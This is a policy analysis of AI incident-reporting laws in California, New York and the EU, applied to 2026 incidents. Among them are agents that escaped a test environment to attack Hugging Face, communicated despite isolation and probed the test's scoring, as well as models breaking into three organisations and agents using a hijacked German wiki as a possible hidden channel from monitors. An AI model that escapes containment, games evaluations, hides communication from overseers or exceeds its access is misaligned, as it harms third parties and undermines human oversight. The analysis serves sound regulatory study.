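The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for what "without undue delay" means for the companies that have signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, these include five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. A cybersecurity breach isn't one of the outcomes in Article 3(49), so a signatory might argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach causes one of them, but that would be awkward after agreeing to a specific deadline for breaches.

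| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery of the incident | 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Both states, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of the danger | 24 hours |
| EU, Article 55 | Not a fixed point | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | Set by the Code | 5 days |
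| EU Code of Practice, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Set by the Code | 15 days |

### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents took part. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in August that the agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

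Most of California's definition clearly does not apply. The items on model weights and loss of control both require death or injury, and these accounts mention neither, although OpenAI did lose control of the agents. A cyberattack without human oversight can be part of a catastrophic risk, but nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

The remaining question is whether the incident must be reported as deception. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, not one designed to make them deceive their developer. They also got around a control by communicating, and a coordinated attack on a real company is fair evidence of increased risk. But getting around a control is not the same as deceiving the developer who set it, and the attack targeted another company. The answer would depend on whether the agents hid or disguised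 their messages so that OpenAI wouldn't notice them. A cautious developer would report the incident, but one that found no deception in its logs would have a reasonable argument for not reporting it.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research model that it never released. The lack of a release does not affect whether the incident must be reported in California, provided that the model had passed 10^26 operations. It might matter in New York, because an internal model could lack the connection to the state that the Act requires.

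According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the incident qualifies, California's reporting deadline was 4 August. The finding also fits the description of a reasonable belief, so New York's deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in force and had covered the model.

In the EU, the difficulty is again whether the outcome of the attack qualifies. A break-in could breach fundamental rights if the agents read users' personal data, or cause serious harm to property if the repairs were expensive enough. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, looks like a closer fit. Counting from 20 July, that deadline would have expired on 25 July.

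Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer was only testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

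The official's reading is hard to support from the Act's text, because the Act's duties for models depend on commercial supply and an agent's escape is not commercial supply. The reading has practical appeal, since an attack harms its victims just as much when the attacker was in a test. But the Commission would have a stronger case if it argued that the provider intended to sell the model and so had to manage its risks during development. That argument wouldn't work for a model built only for research.

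### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at three organisations during badly configured tests. The next day, Commission officials said Anthropic and OpenAI had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

This case is weaker than OpenAI's under Californian law. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to faults in how the tests were set up. If the models only used access that they shouldn't have had, they didn't deceive Anthropic to get around its controls. The other items don't apply without deaths, injuries or enormous losses. So the three real break-ins probably don't count as a critical safety incident in California, or in New York if its law had been in force. If the same behaviour had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had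 been injured as a result, it could have counted as a loss of control causing bodily injury.

Some of the tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's account of the disclosure. Even for a qualifying incident, reporting several months after the event wouldn't necessarily break California's rule, because the 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that checks its logs once a quarter may therefore still be on time, even though it will report later than one that checks them every day.

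The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches is again the closest fit in the EU. Whether the Act applies is a little easier to decide here, because two of the three models had names that Anthropic uses for products, Opus and Mythos. If a model is already on the EU market, its provider has continuing duties for it and can't argue that the model never entered the market. The provider could still argue that the research exemption covers the particular test.

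### The German wiki and the Australian sites

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. According to The Next Web, Reuters had established that the company's leaders had known about it weeks earlier.

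OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this but wouldn't say when the company sent it, so outsiders can't judge whether it arrived without undue delay. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. As The Next Web points out, nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm from the episode, so it's not obvious that any of the Code's deadlines applied.

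The case comes closest to California's item on deception if the agents chose the wiki to keep their messages away from OpenAI's monitors, but it doesn't qualify if they used the wiki only because it was convenient. Under New York's rule, if the event qualified at all, the period of silence would have been a problem, because leaders who knew for weeks what the agents were doing would have had trouble claiming that they lacked the facts for a reasonable belief.

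Punto Informatico also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has referred to attacks by AI agents on Australian and American sites. Suppose an agent enters an Australian government portal in June and its developer discovers this on 1 September. California's definition has no geographical limit, so the test is the same as for a portal in Sacramento. If the incident qualifies, the developer must report it by 16 September. Even the Commission official's broad reading requires an effect on the EU market, so an attack that affected only Australia would seem to fall outside it.

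Ordinary incident reports in California and New York go to a state office. Neither state's AI law requires the developer to inform the organisation whose systems its agent entered, though other laws might. In this example, the Australian government could learn of the incident later than the state office does.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models have to address. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials can now ask for technical records, examine how a model works, question staff and order changes.

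The Commission began with written requests for information. By 1 September it had sent them to more than 30 unnamed companies, Boursorama reported, asking about the safety and security of models and about copyright. Such a request can come before a formal investigation but isn't one.

The Commission then demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their incidents, dpa-AFX reported on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. The Commission's scientific panel also held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and how companies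 monitor the use of their models.

More specific questions followed on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which of them had occurred in Europe. ECO reports that the office also asked which models were responsible. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices in response, and requested information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

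Virkkunen cited the AI Act as the legal basis for the requests and said that the companies must always report incidents to the Commission. The public accounts don't identify which article the AI Office used. The distinction between a voluntary answer and a formal one matters to the companies because, according to The Next Web, the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incomplete information.

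Virkkunen said that the two companies had reported their incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A regulator can receive every required report and still not know how often incidents happen, because each report describes a single event that the developer noticed and judged serious enough to report.

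Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December, or in January if the decision slipped. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then depend less on whether the break-ins themselves were reportable. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

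### How much harm should trigger a report

Only the item on deception makes any of the incidents involving Hugging Face, Anthropic's tests and the wiki arguably reportable in California. If the state required reports only for incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic loss, no one would have to tell its emergency office about them. They were among the most important AI incidents of the year, and governments in several countries wanted to know about them.

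A high harm floor does reduce disagreement between companies and regulators about what counts, because death and injury are easier to recognise than a "materially increased" risk. It also lets a small office investigate a handful of grave cases properly. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a week and do something unauthorised in one task in 10,000. That makes 100 events a week, or 5,200 a year. If an official needs half a day to read and check each report, one developer's reports would take 2,600 working days a year, or about 12 full-time staff. Most reports would concern minor events, such as an agent opening the wrong folder, and the one about an agent probing a power company might wait for weeks.

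A low floor can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If every oddity in the logs must be reported within 72 hours, a manager has a reason not to search the logs very hard. With a high floor, staff can investigate strange behaviour without first asking a lawyer whether it counts as an incident. This is a serious objection to low floors, although penalties for failing to look might reduce the problem.

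The case for a lower reporting threshold is that the amount of harm depends partly on luck. The same flawed agent might enter an empty test server one day and a hospital's network the next. A report of the first incident is almost as informative as a report of the second, and it arrives in time to help prevent it. If things go well, disasters will also be too rare for reports of them to reveal a pattern. California's first public summary of incidents, due from 1 January 2027, could be nearly empty, and readers wouldn't know whether few incidents had occurred or the threshold was too high.

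California's item on deception is meant to cover near misses, and it shows how difficult they are to define. Legislators chose one worrying behaviour, deceiving the developer, and added conditions to exclude trivial cases. The item covers a model that lies to its monitors and hurts nobody, but probably not one that breaks into three companies without lying to anyone. That seems backwards, at least if the aim is to warn public authorities about danger to people outside the company.

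A better trigger for prompt reports would be a model gaining unauthorised access to a computer system outside its developer's control. Companies and courts already have experience with unauthorised access, and nobody would have to prove deception or wait for an injury. This trigger would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organisations, and probably the wiki if the agents had no permission to use it. It would also produce some trivial reports, such as one about an agent that guessed the password to an abandoned blog, but a regulator could handle those with a short form.

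Lesser events don't need individual reports. Instead, a developer could send a table every three months with the number of unauthorised actions by each model, the countries affected and the number of agent tasks in the period. An official would notice if the rate doubled without reading 5,200 reports. The AI Office asked for much the same information in November, when it asked how many incidents there had been, where, and with which models.

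Neither change would help when the developer doesn't notice what its agents have done. Outside researchers found the posts on the German wiki, and the reporting deadlines don't start until the company itself discovers an incident. California and New York partly address this by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents. However, the state offices must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so the researchers would have had no guarantee that anyone would read theirs.

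## Comparing reported figures across jurisdictions

Several governments and research groups publish figures on how many frontier models exist, how much computing went into them and how often they are involved in incidents, but few of those figures measure the same thing. Readers can correct some of the differences with arithmetic. Other differences depend on facts that only the developer has, so readers can only flag them.

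### One developer, four models

Suppose a large Californian developer has four models in 2027, each from its own pre-training run. The public in the United States and Europe can use models A and B. Only the developer's staff use model C, and only outside evaluators have access to model D.

| Model | Training compute | Access | California: transparency report? | California: incident duty? | Counts in the EU? |
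|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4 × 10^25 | Public | No | No | Yes |
| C | 3 × 10^26 | Internal only | No | Yes | Disputed |
| D | 1.5 × 10^26 | Outside evaluators only | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Total | | | 1 | 3 | 2 to 4 |

In California, the developer must produce a transparency report only for model A. Model B is too small, C has no users outside the company, and D falls under the exception for evaluation. The duty to report incidents depends on a model's size, not on access, so it covers A, C and D.

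In the EU, A and B count because both are on the market and exceed 10^25 operations. C counts if the staff's use of it amounts to placing it on the market under the Commission's test for internal processes. D counts if giving it to the evaluators was commercial supply in the Union. It also counts if the developer plans to sell it there later, because a provider must notify the Commission of such a model before it goes on sale. Two lawyers could therefore both count three models, one including C and the other D.

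A journalist could truthfully write that the developer reported one model in California and four in Europe. Readers would probably conclude that the developer was keeping three models out of California, even though it may have built all four there.

New York's incident-reporting duty could cover one, two or three of these models. Model A counts if its developer has customers in the state, but Models C and D count only if someone develops or operates them at least partly there.

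The EU total would change again if C had started as further training of A. C's 3 × 10^26 operations would then include A's 2 × 10^26, and the Commission would treat A and C as a single model with one lifecycle. The EU count would be two or three, depending on D, and would no longer depend on the argument about internal use. California's incident duty would still cover C, because C is above 10^26 operations either way.

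### Numbers of models

Differences in the compute threshold are the easiest to correct. If a list gives each model's compute, a reader can compare it with Californian figures by excluding models below 10^26. Models close to that threshold remain uncertain because the Commission allows a 30% margin, so a range, such as "between 12 and 15 models", is better than a single total.

Differences in access are much harder to correct for. To convert a count of deployed models into a count of all models a developer has trained, a reader would need to know about C and D, and neither California nor the EU requires the developer to disclose them to the public. The reader can only note that the count leaves out unreleased models. Removing internal models from a count is sometimes possible, because a list that includes them may show which models customers can use.

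The two counts must also use the same definition of a model, because California can require separate transparency reports for versions that the Commission counts as one model. To correct for this, readers can group the versions into families if the reports identify the version each model was developed from. SB 53 doesn't require that information, although many companies volunteer it. South Korea counts systems rather than models, so comparing its figures would also require a list of the products that contain each model.

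Some counts cover models released during a year, while others cover all models available at the end of it. Transparency reports can stay on a company's website after the model is withdrawn, whereas a model can leave the EU's systemic-risk class if its provider shows that it lacks high-impact capabilities. Reporting release and withdrawal dates would solve this problem if everyone defined "release" the same way.

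Exemptions also affect the totals. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the EU's technical documentation unless the model reaches the systemic-risk level. According to the European Commission, a licence that limits the model to non-commercial use doesn't qualify. If two laboratories posted almost identical models below that level, one under an open-source licence and the other under a non-commercial licence, a count based on documentation would include only the second.

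### Amounts of compute

To compare the training compute of two models, a reader needs to know what work each figure includes. If the developer publishes the parts separately, the reader can put both figures on the same basis, for instance by adding or subtracting the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The reader can't do this if the developer publishes only a total. The reader also can't correct for the error margin, so any comparison has to account for it.

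Figures can also differ because they were estimated at different times. An EU notification may contain a forecast from before training began, while an outside estimate usually describes the finished model. If a company planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 1.4 × 10^26, both figures could be accurate, the first for the planned run and the second for the completed one. A later figure from the model's documentation would confirm the final amount, but outsiders won't normally see it.

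Compute totals for a whole company or country can count the same operations twice. If the four models in the example came from separate runs, they used 6.9 × 10^26 operations in total. If C was further training of A, that sum counts A's operations twice and overstates the real total of 4.9 × 10^26 by about 40%. A reader can correct this only by knowing which model C started from and how much of C's reported compute came from that model.

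An outsider who adds up only the public models will undercount. A and B account for 2.4 × 10^26 operations, about 35% of the 6.9 × 10^26 total. That share would differ from company to company, so no standard multiplier could convert public totals into actual ones. Compute can also be counted in the wrong year, because a model released in February may have done most of its training the previous autumn.

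California may soon collect another compute figure, which would overlap with training compute but measure something different. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that include requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). If a company's internal agents use 2 × 10^25 operations to write private training data for a new model, the EU would count those operations as part of the new model's training, and California might count them as automation. Adding the two figures would then count the same work twice.

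### Numbers of incidents and incident rates

Incident totals from two jurisdictions are comparable only if both require the same harm for an incident to be reportable, cover the same models and count events in the same way. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, yet OpenAI notified the EU authorities of it. The intrusion therefore adds to a European total but not to California's count of mandatory reports.

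When two jurisdictions define release or deployment differently, a reader can correct for the difference by testing each incident against both definitions. This requires a description of each incident, so it can't be done from totals alone.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident, and SB 53 has no rule for grouping related events. Most people would call the Hugging Face attack one incident, however many agents took part. But an official could record the break-ins during Anthropic's tests as three incidents because there were three victims, or as one because the break-ins had a common cause.

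One event can also produce several reports. Suppose that in 2028 the AI Office counts five incidents, California four and New York three. The number of separate incidents could be anywhere from five, if the AI Office's count includes all the others, to 12, if there is no overlap. Duplicate reports can also arise within the United States, since a developer that uses a federal reporting standard in New York must still send the state a copy.

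Rates are harder still because they need a denominator. Suppose the developer of the four models has one reportable incident with each of A, C and D. A newspaper that knew of the three incidents and had read the company's one transparency report would calculate three incidents per frontier model. The correct rate is one per model, because the incident duty covers three models. The newspaper would have counted incidents across all the company's frontier models but divided by only the number that customers could use.

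Even the correct number of models is a poor denominator, because some models do far more work than others. Consider two companies:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 6 | 2 |
| Frontier models | 3 | 1 |
| Agent tasks in the year | 600 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per model | 2 | 2 |
| Incidents per 100 million tasks | 1 | 10 |

The companies look equally safe by incidents per model, but Y has ten times as many incidents per task. Tasks are also an imperfect measure, since one may take a minute and another a week. Hours of agent activity would be better for comparing agents, and the number of users for harms such as bad medical advice. Neither California nor New York requires an incident report to include any of these denominators.

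Year-to-year comparisons are no more reliable. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo by Matias and Zhang (2026), reports that after OpenAI's incident, developers quickly found similar ones that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The number of known incidents rose partly because companies had started looking. The memo also describes a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can run on a local machine could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, it might not appear in any totals for frontier models, because its models could be well below the threshold.

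A change in the law would create another break in the figures. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Newsom's September 2026 order asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack. The recommendations that followed would widen incident reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. If legislators agree, the state's total could jump in 2027 or 2028 even if the models behave as before. A shorter deadline would also bring in more reports that turn out to be mistaken. The state could preserve the comparison by classifying each incident under both the old and new definitions for a year or two.

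### The annual reports from California and New York

The first official totals should come from California's Office of Emergency Services, which must report to the governor and the legislature every year from 1 January 2027. The law requires each report to include "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report.

The count covers "reviewed" incidents, so the review date determines which report an incident belongs in. If an incident happens in November 2026, the developer discovers it in February 2027 and the office reviews it in March, it belongs in the second report. The total also depends on who reports an incident, since the office doesn't have to review reports from the public.

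California's attorney general will produce a separate annual report from the same date, covering disclosures by employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can report dangers from any foundation model a frontier developer builds, whatever its size. In the four-model example, an engineer's warning about B could appear in the attorney general's figures, although the company has no duty to report an incident with B to the Office of Emergency Services. If the engineer warned about A instead, the same event might appear in both reports, so adding the two totals could count it twice.

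New York's report starts a year later, on 1 January 2028. According to IRMI, it must include anonymised and aggregated incidents, relevant developments, any recommended changes to the Act, and anything else the supervising office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That last category lets the office publish denominators, if it can get them.

Both states must withhold anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits them from publishing. Readers won't learn which company or model was involved. They may not learn much about what happened either, because small totals are hard to anonymise. Suppose California reviews three incidents in a year, and two involve internal models that deceived their developers. Only a handful of companies have such models, so a breakdown by month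 and type could identify one of them. A cautious office might therefore publish little more than the total.

Some details may be missing even from the confidential files. California doesn't require its reporting form to include the model's name, its size, the date the developer discovered the incident or the number of people using the model. The office can add questions, but if it doesn't, its own staff won't be able to calculate how long companies take to notice incidents or how incidents relate to use.

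The two states' first reports will also cover different periods. California's first report covers incidents the state reviewed up to the end of 2026, before New York's Act applied. The earliest sensible comparison is between California's second report and New York's first, both due from January 2028.

### Public datasets as substitutes

Until then, researchers must rely on public collections. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures from AI firms, from the companies their agents had breached, and from government evaluators. The main collections depend on the same kinds of public information but have different rules for what to include.

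| Collection | What it includes | How entries get in | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model database | Models that are notable, for example because they advanced the state of the art or many people use them | Epoch's researchers add them from papers, announcements and other public evidence | Models that nobody has disclosed |
| AI Incident Database | Events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment | People submit public reports and editors review them | Confidential incidents |
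| OECD's incident monitor | Incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could have led to harm | Software gathers and sorts news articles | Events the press did not cover |

(The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies.)

Epoch's database would contain A and probably B. Filtering it for available models above 10^26 operations would give a reasonable approximation of how many need transparency reports in California. That count would still be too low for the incident duty, since it would omit C and D. It would also depend on Epoch's estimates where developers don't disclose their compute.

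The two incident collections cover a much wider range of incidents than the laws do. Either can include a fraud in which someone used a small model, not a frontier one, to imitate a person's voice. But the collections may also miss incidents that appear in official totals, because a company may report a deceptive model to California without anyone outside the government hearing of it. Subtracting an official total from a public one therefore wouldn't give the number of incidents the laws don't cover.

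Changes in press coverage can also create a trend in reported incidents. If newspapers hire more reporters to cover AI, the OECD's monitor will find more articles and probably more incidents. The AI Incident Database is somewhat less affected because people choose what to submit, but submitters also favour some subjects. Both collections are more useful for finding examples and patterns than for estimating how often AI causes harm. Unlike the official totals, they let a reader open an entry, see what happened and decide which legal definitions it meets.

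### The OECD and G7 frameworks

The OECD has also tried to make incident reports more consistent. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws.

If California and New York both used these criteria, readers could compare the incidents reported to each state. They still couldn't compare the totals, because the framework standardises only how an incident is described. Each country decides who has to report, how much harm is necessary and how soon the report is due. The OECD defines an incident much as the EU does, covering injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and harm to property or the environment. A model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone would usually be a hazard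 under the OECD's terms but can be a critical safety incident in California. An official could correct for this by recording the OECD category alongside the legal one.

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD also launched in February 2025, is a voluntary questionnaire about how companies follow the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD publishes the answers, which are mostly prose about policies, such as how a company tests its models or responds to incidents. A reader can compare two companies' stated procedures but can't get a model count, compute total or incident rate from them. The companies that answer may also be more careful than those that don't.

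The framework could be a convenient place to report such figures, since participating companies already send their answers to one organisation and know it will publish them. But fewer companies would probably take part if the questions became more sensitive.

### California's power to accept federal rules

SB 53 also offers a route to alignment by letting developers follow a federal incident standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is substantially equivalent to the state's rule or stricter, and if it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal text, and any failure to do so violates California's law. The office must revoke the designation if the text no longer qualifies.

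A guidance document is enough, so Congress would not necessarily have to act. A federal agency could publish voluntary guidance, which would become compulsory in California for any developer that chose to follow it. But so far there is little to designate. In September 2026, Random Lengths News reported that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

The power covers only US federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office can't replace one to California, even if the two are nearly identical. It also covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its transparency reports under state law.

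Equivalence would reduce paperwork, but incidents that companies report only to a federal agency could drop out of California's annual report. Suppose four companies each report two incidents a year to California, and three of them switch to a federal standard. The state's total could fall from eight to two even if the number of incidents stayed the same. New York avoids this problem by requiring copies of the federal reports, though its figures would then overlap with the federal ones. California could also ask the federal agency for its reports, or at least publish the number of companies that had switched.

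### The first review of California's definitions

The yearly review by California's Department of Technology could bring some definitions closer together. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and it must align with a federal definition to the extent that doing so is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It must also weigh how simply and how early someone can determine whether a definition applies, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

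Those aims conflict. Adding private synthetic data to the compute count would bring California's rule closer to the EU's, but a company may not know before training how much data it will generate and discard, and outsiders could not check the amount. Outsiders with access to a model could verify the results of a capability test, but those results would come too late for an early determination. The department could reasonably keep the present threshold and recommend clearer rules on what to count.

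An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers whether a business that fine-tunes someone else's very large model must count the compute used to train the original. If so, Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model for customer service. If not, application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build on powerful open models and stay outside the law. The article recommends counting compute cumulatively but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. A count of models could then include the fine-tuned version without classifying a company that does no frontier research as a frontier developer. This approach would help less with determining early whether a model is covered, because the business may not know how much compute the original developer used.

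The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page shows that the department accepted comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026, so the comment period closed before the Hugging Face attack in July. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The state's register of agency reports listed no filing on its page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in August 2026.

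Even a prompt and sensible review may not lead to any change soon. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and that legislators replaced this power with the department's advisory report. This gave legislators control over the law's scope but made changes slower. The review also leaves out "critical safety incident", the definition that most needs attention after 2026, although the governor's recommendations cover incident reporting separately.

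### One definition or separate fields

Many of these problems come from differences between laws, so one solution would be for governments to agree on a single definition each for a covered model, a release and an incident. Companies would have less work, and readers could compare totals directly. California's June 2025 expert report on frontier AI recognised the value of "aligning standards across jurisdictions" (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*).

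The laws have different purposes, so a definition that suits one can be wrong for the other. The EU regulates products that enter its market and is concerned with harms ranging from discrimination to damaged infrastructure. California's legislators were concerned with catastrophes and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Internal model C may matter greatly to a state concerned about loss of control, but hardly at all to an official checking whether European businesses have enough information about the models they buy.

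A shared definition might also be the weakest one that everyone accepts. If governments required reports only for models that every current law plainly covers at the point of release, only A of the four would need one. If they agreed on California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Under a federal floor, states could keep stricter laws, but their totals still wouldn't be comparable because stricter states would count incidents that others ignore.

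Governments could keep their different triggers and still ask for the facts behind them in separate fields. For the four models, a common form might look like this:

| Field | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First staff use | 10 January | 5 April | 1 June | 1 September |
| First access for outside evaluation | 1 February | 20 April | None | 15 October |
| First other outside access | 1 March | 1 May | None | None |
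| First supply in the EU | 15 March | 1 May | None | None |
| Original training run | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Later training | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |

A Californian official could count the models above 10^26 operations that have a date in the third row, and get one. Someone interested in the incident duty would ignore the dates and get three. A European lawyer would start with the two dates in the fourth row and then argue about C and D, but the point of disagreement would be clear. Another field could name the model each one was built from, which would prevent double counting.

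The most useful addition to incident reports would be a reference number that the developer assigns to each event and puts on every report of it, whether filed in California, New York or the EU. Officials could then exchange lists of these numbers to remove duplicates without revealing what had happened or to whom. Separate fields for the date of the event, the date of discovery, the kind of harm and the number of agent tasks in the period would provide the other information needed to compare reports. An office could publish these in broad ranges if exact figures revealed too much.

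The laws on sharing may need a small change first. New York's office can send incident reports to other governmental entities at its discretion. California's list of recipients is narrower. The only item that might cover another state's office is "appropriate state agencies", which probably means agencies in California. Exchanging only reference numbers might not count as transmitting a report, but a cautious official would want the statute to clarify this.

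Another form should add only modest work for companies, which already need most of these facts to work out which laws apply to them. They might still object, and the risk of leaks would grow with the number of offices that held the answers. More seriously, developers with no duty to file would leave no record. A company whose only model was B would send California nothing, so the state's table could omit one of the most widely used models.
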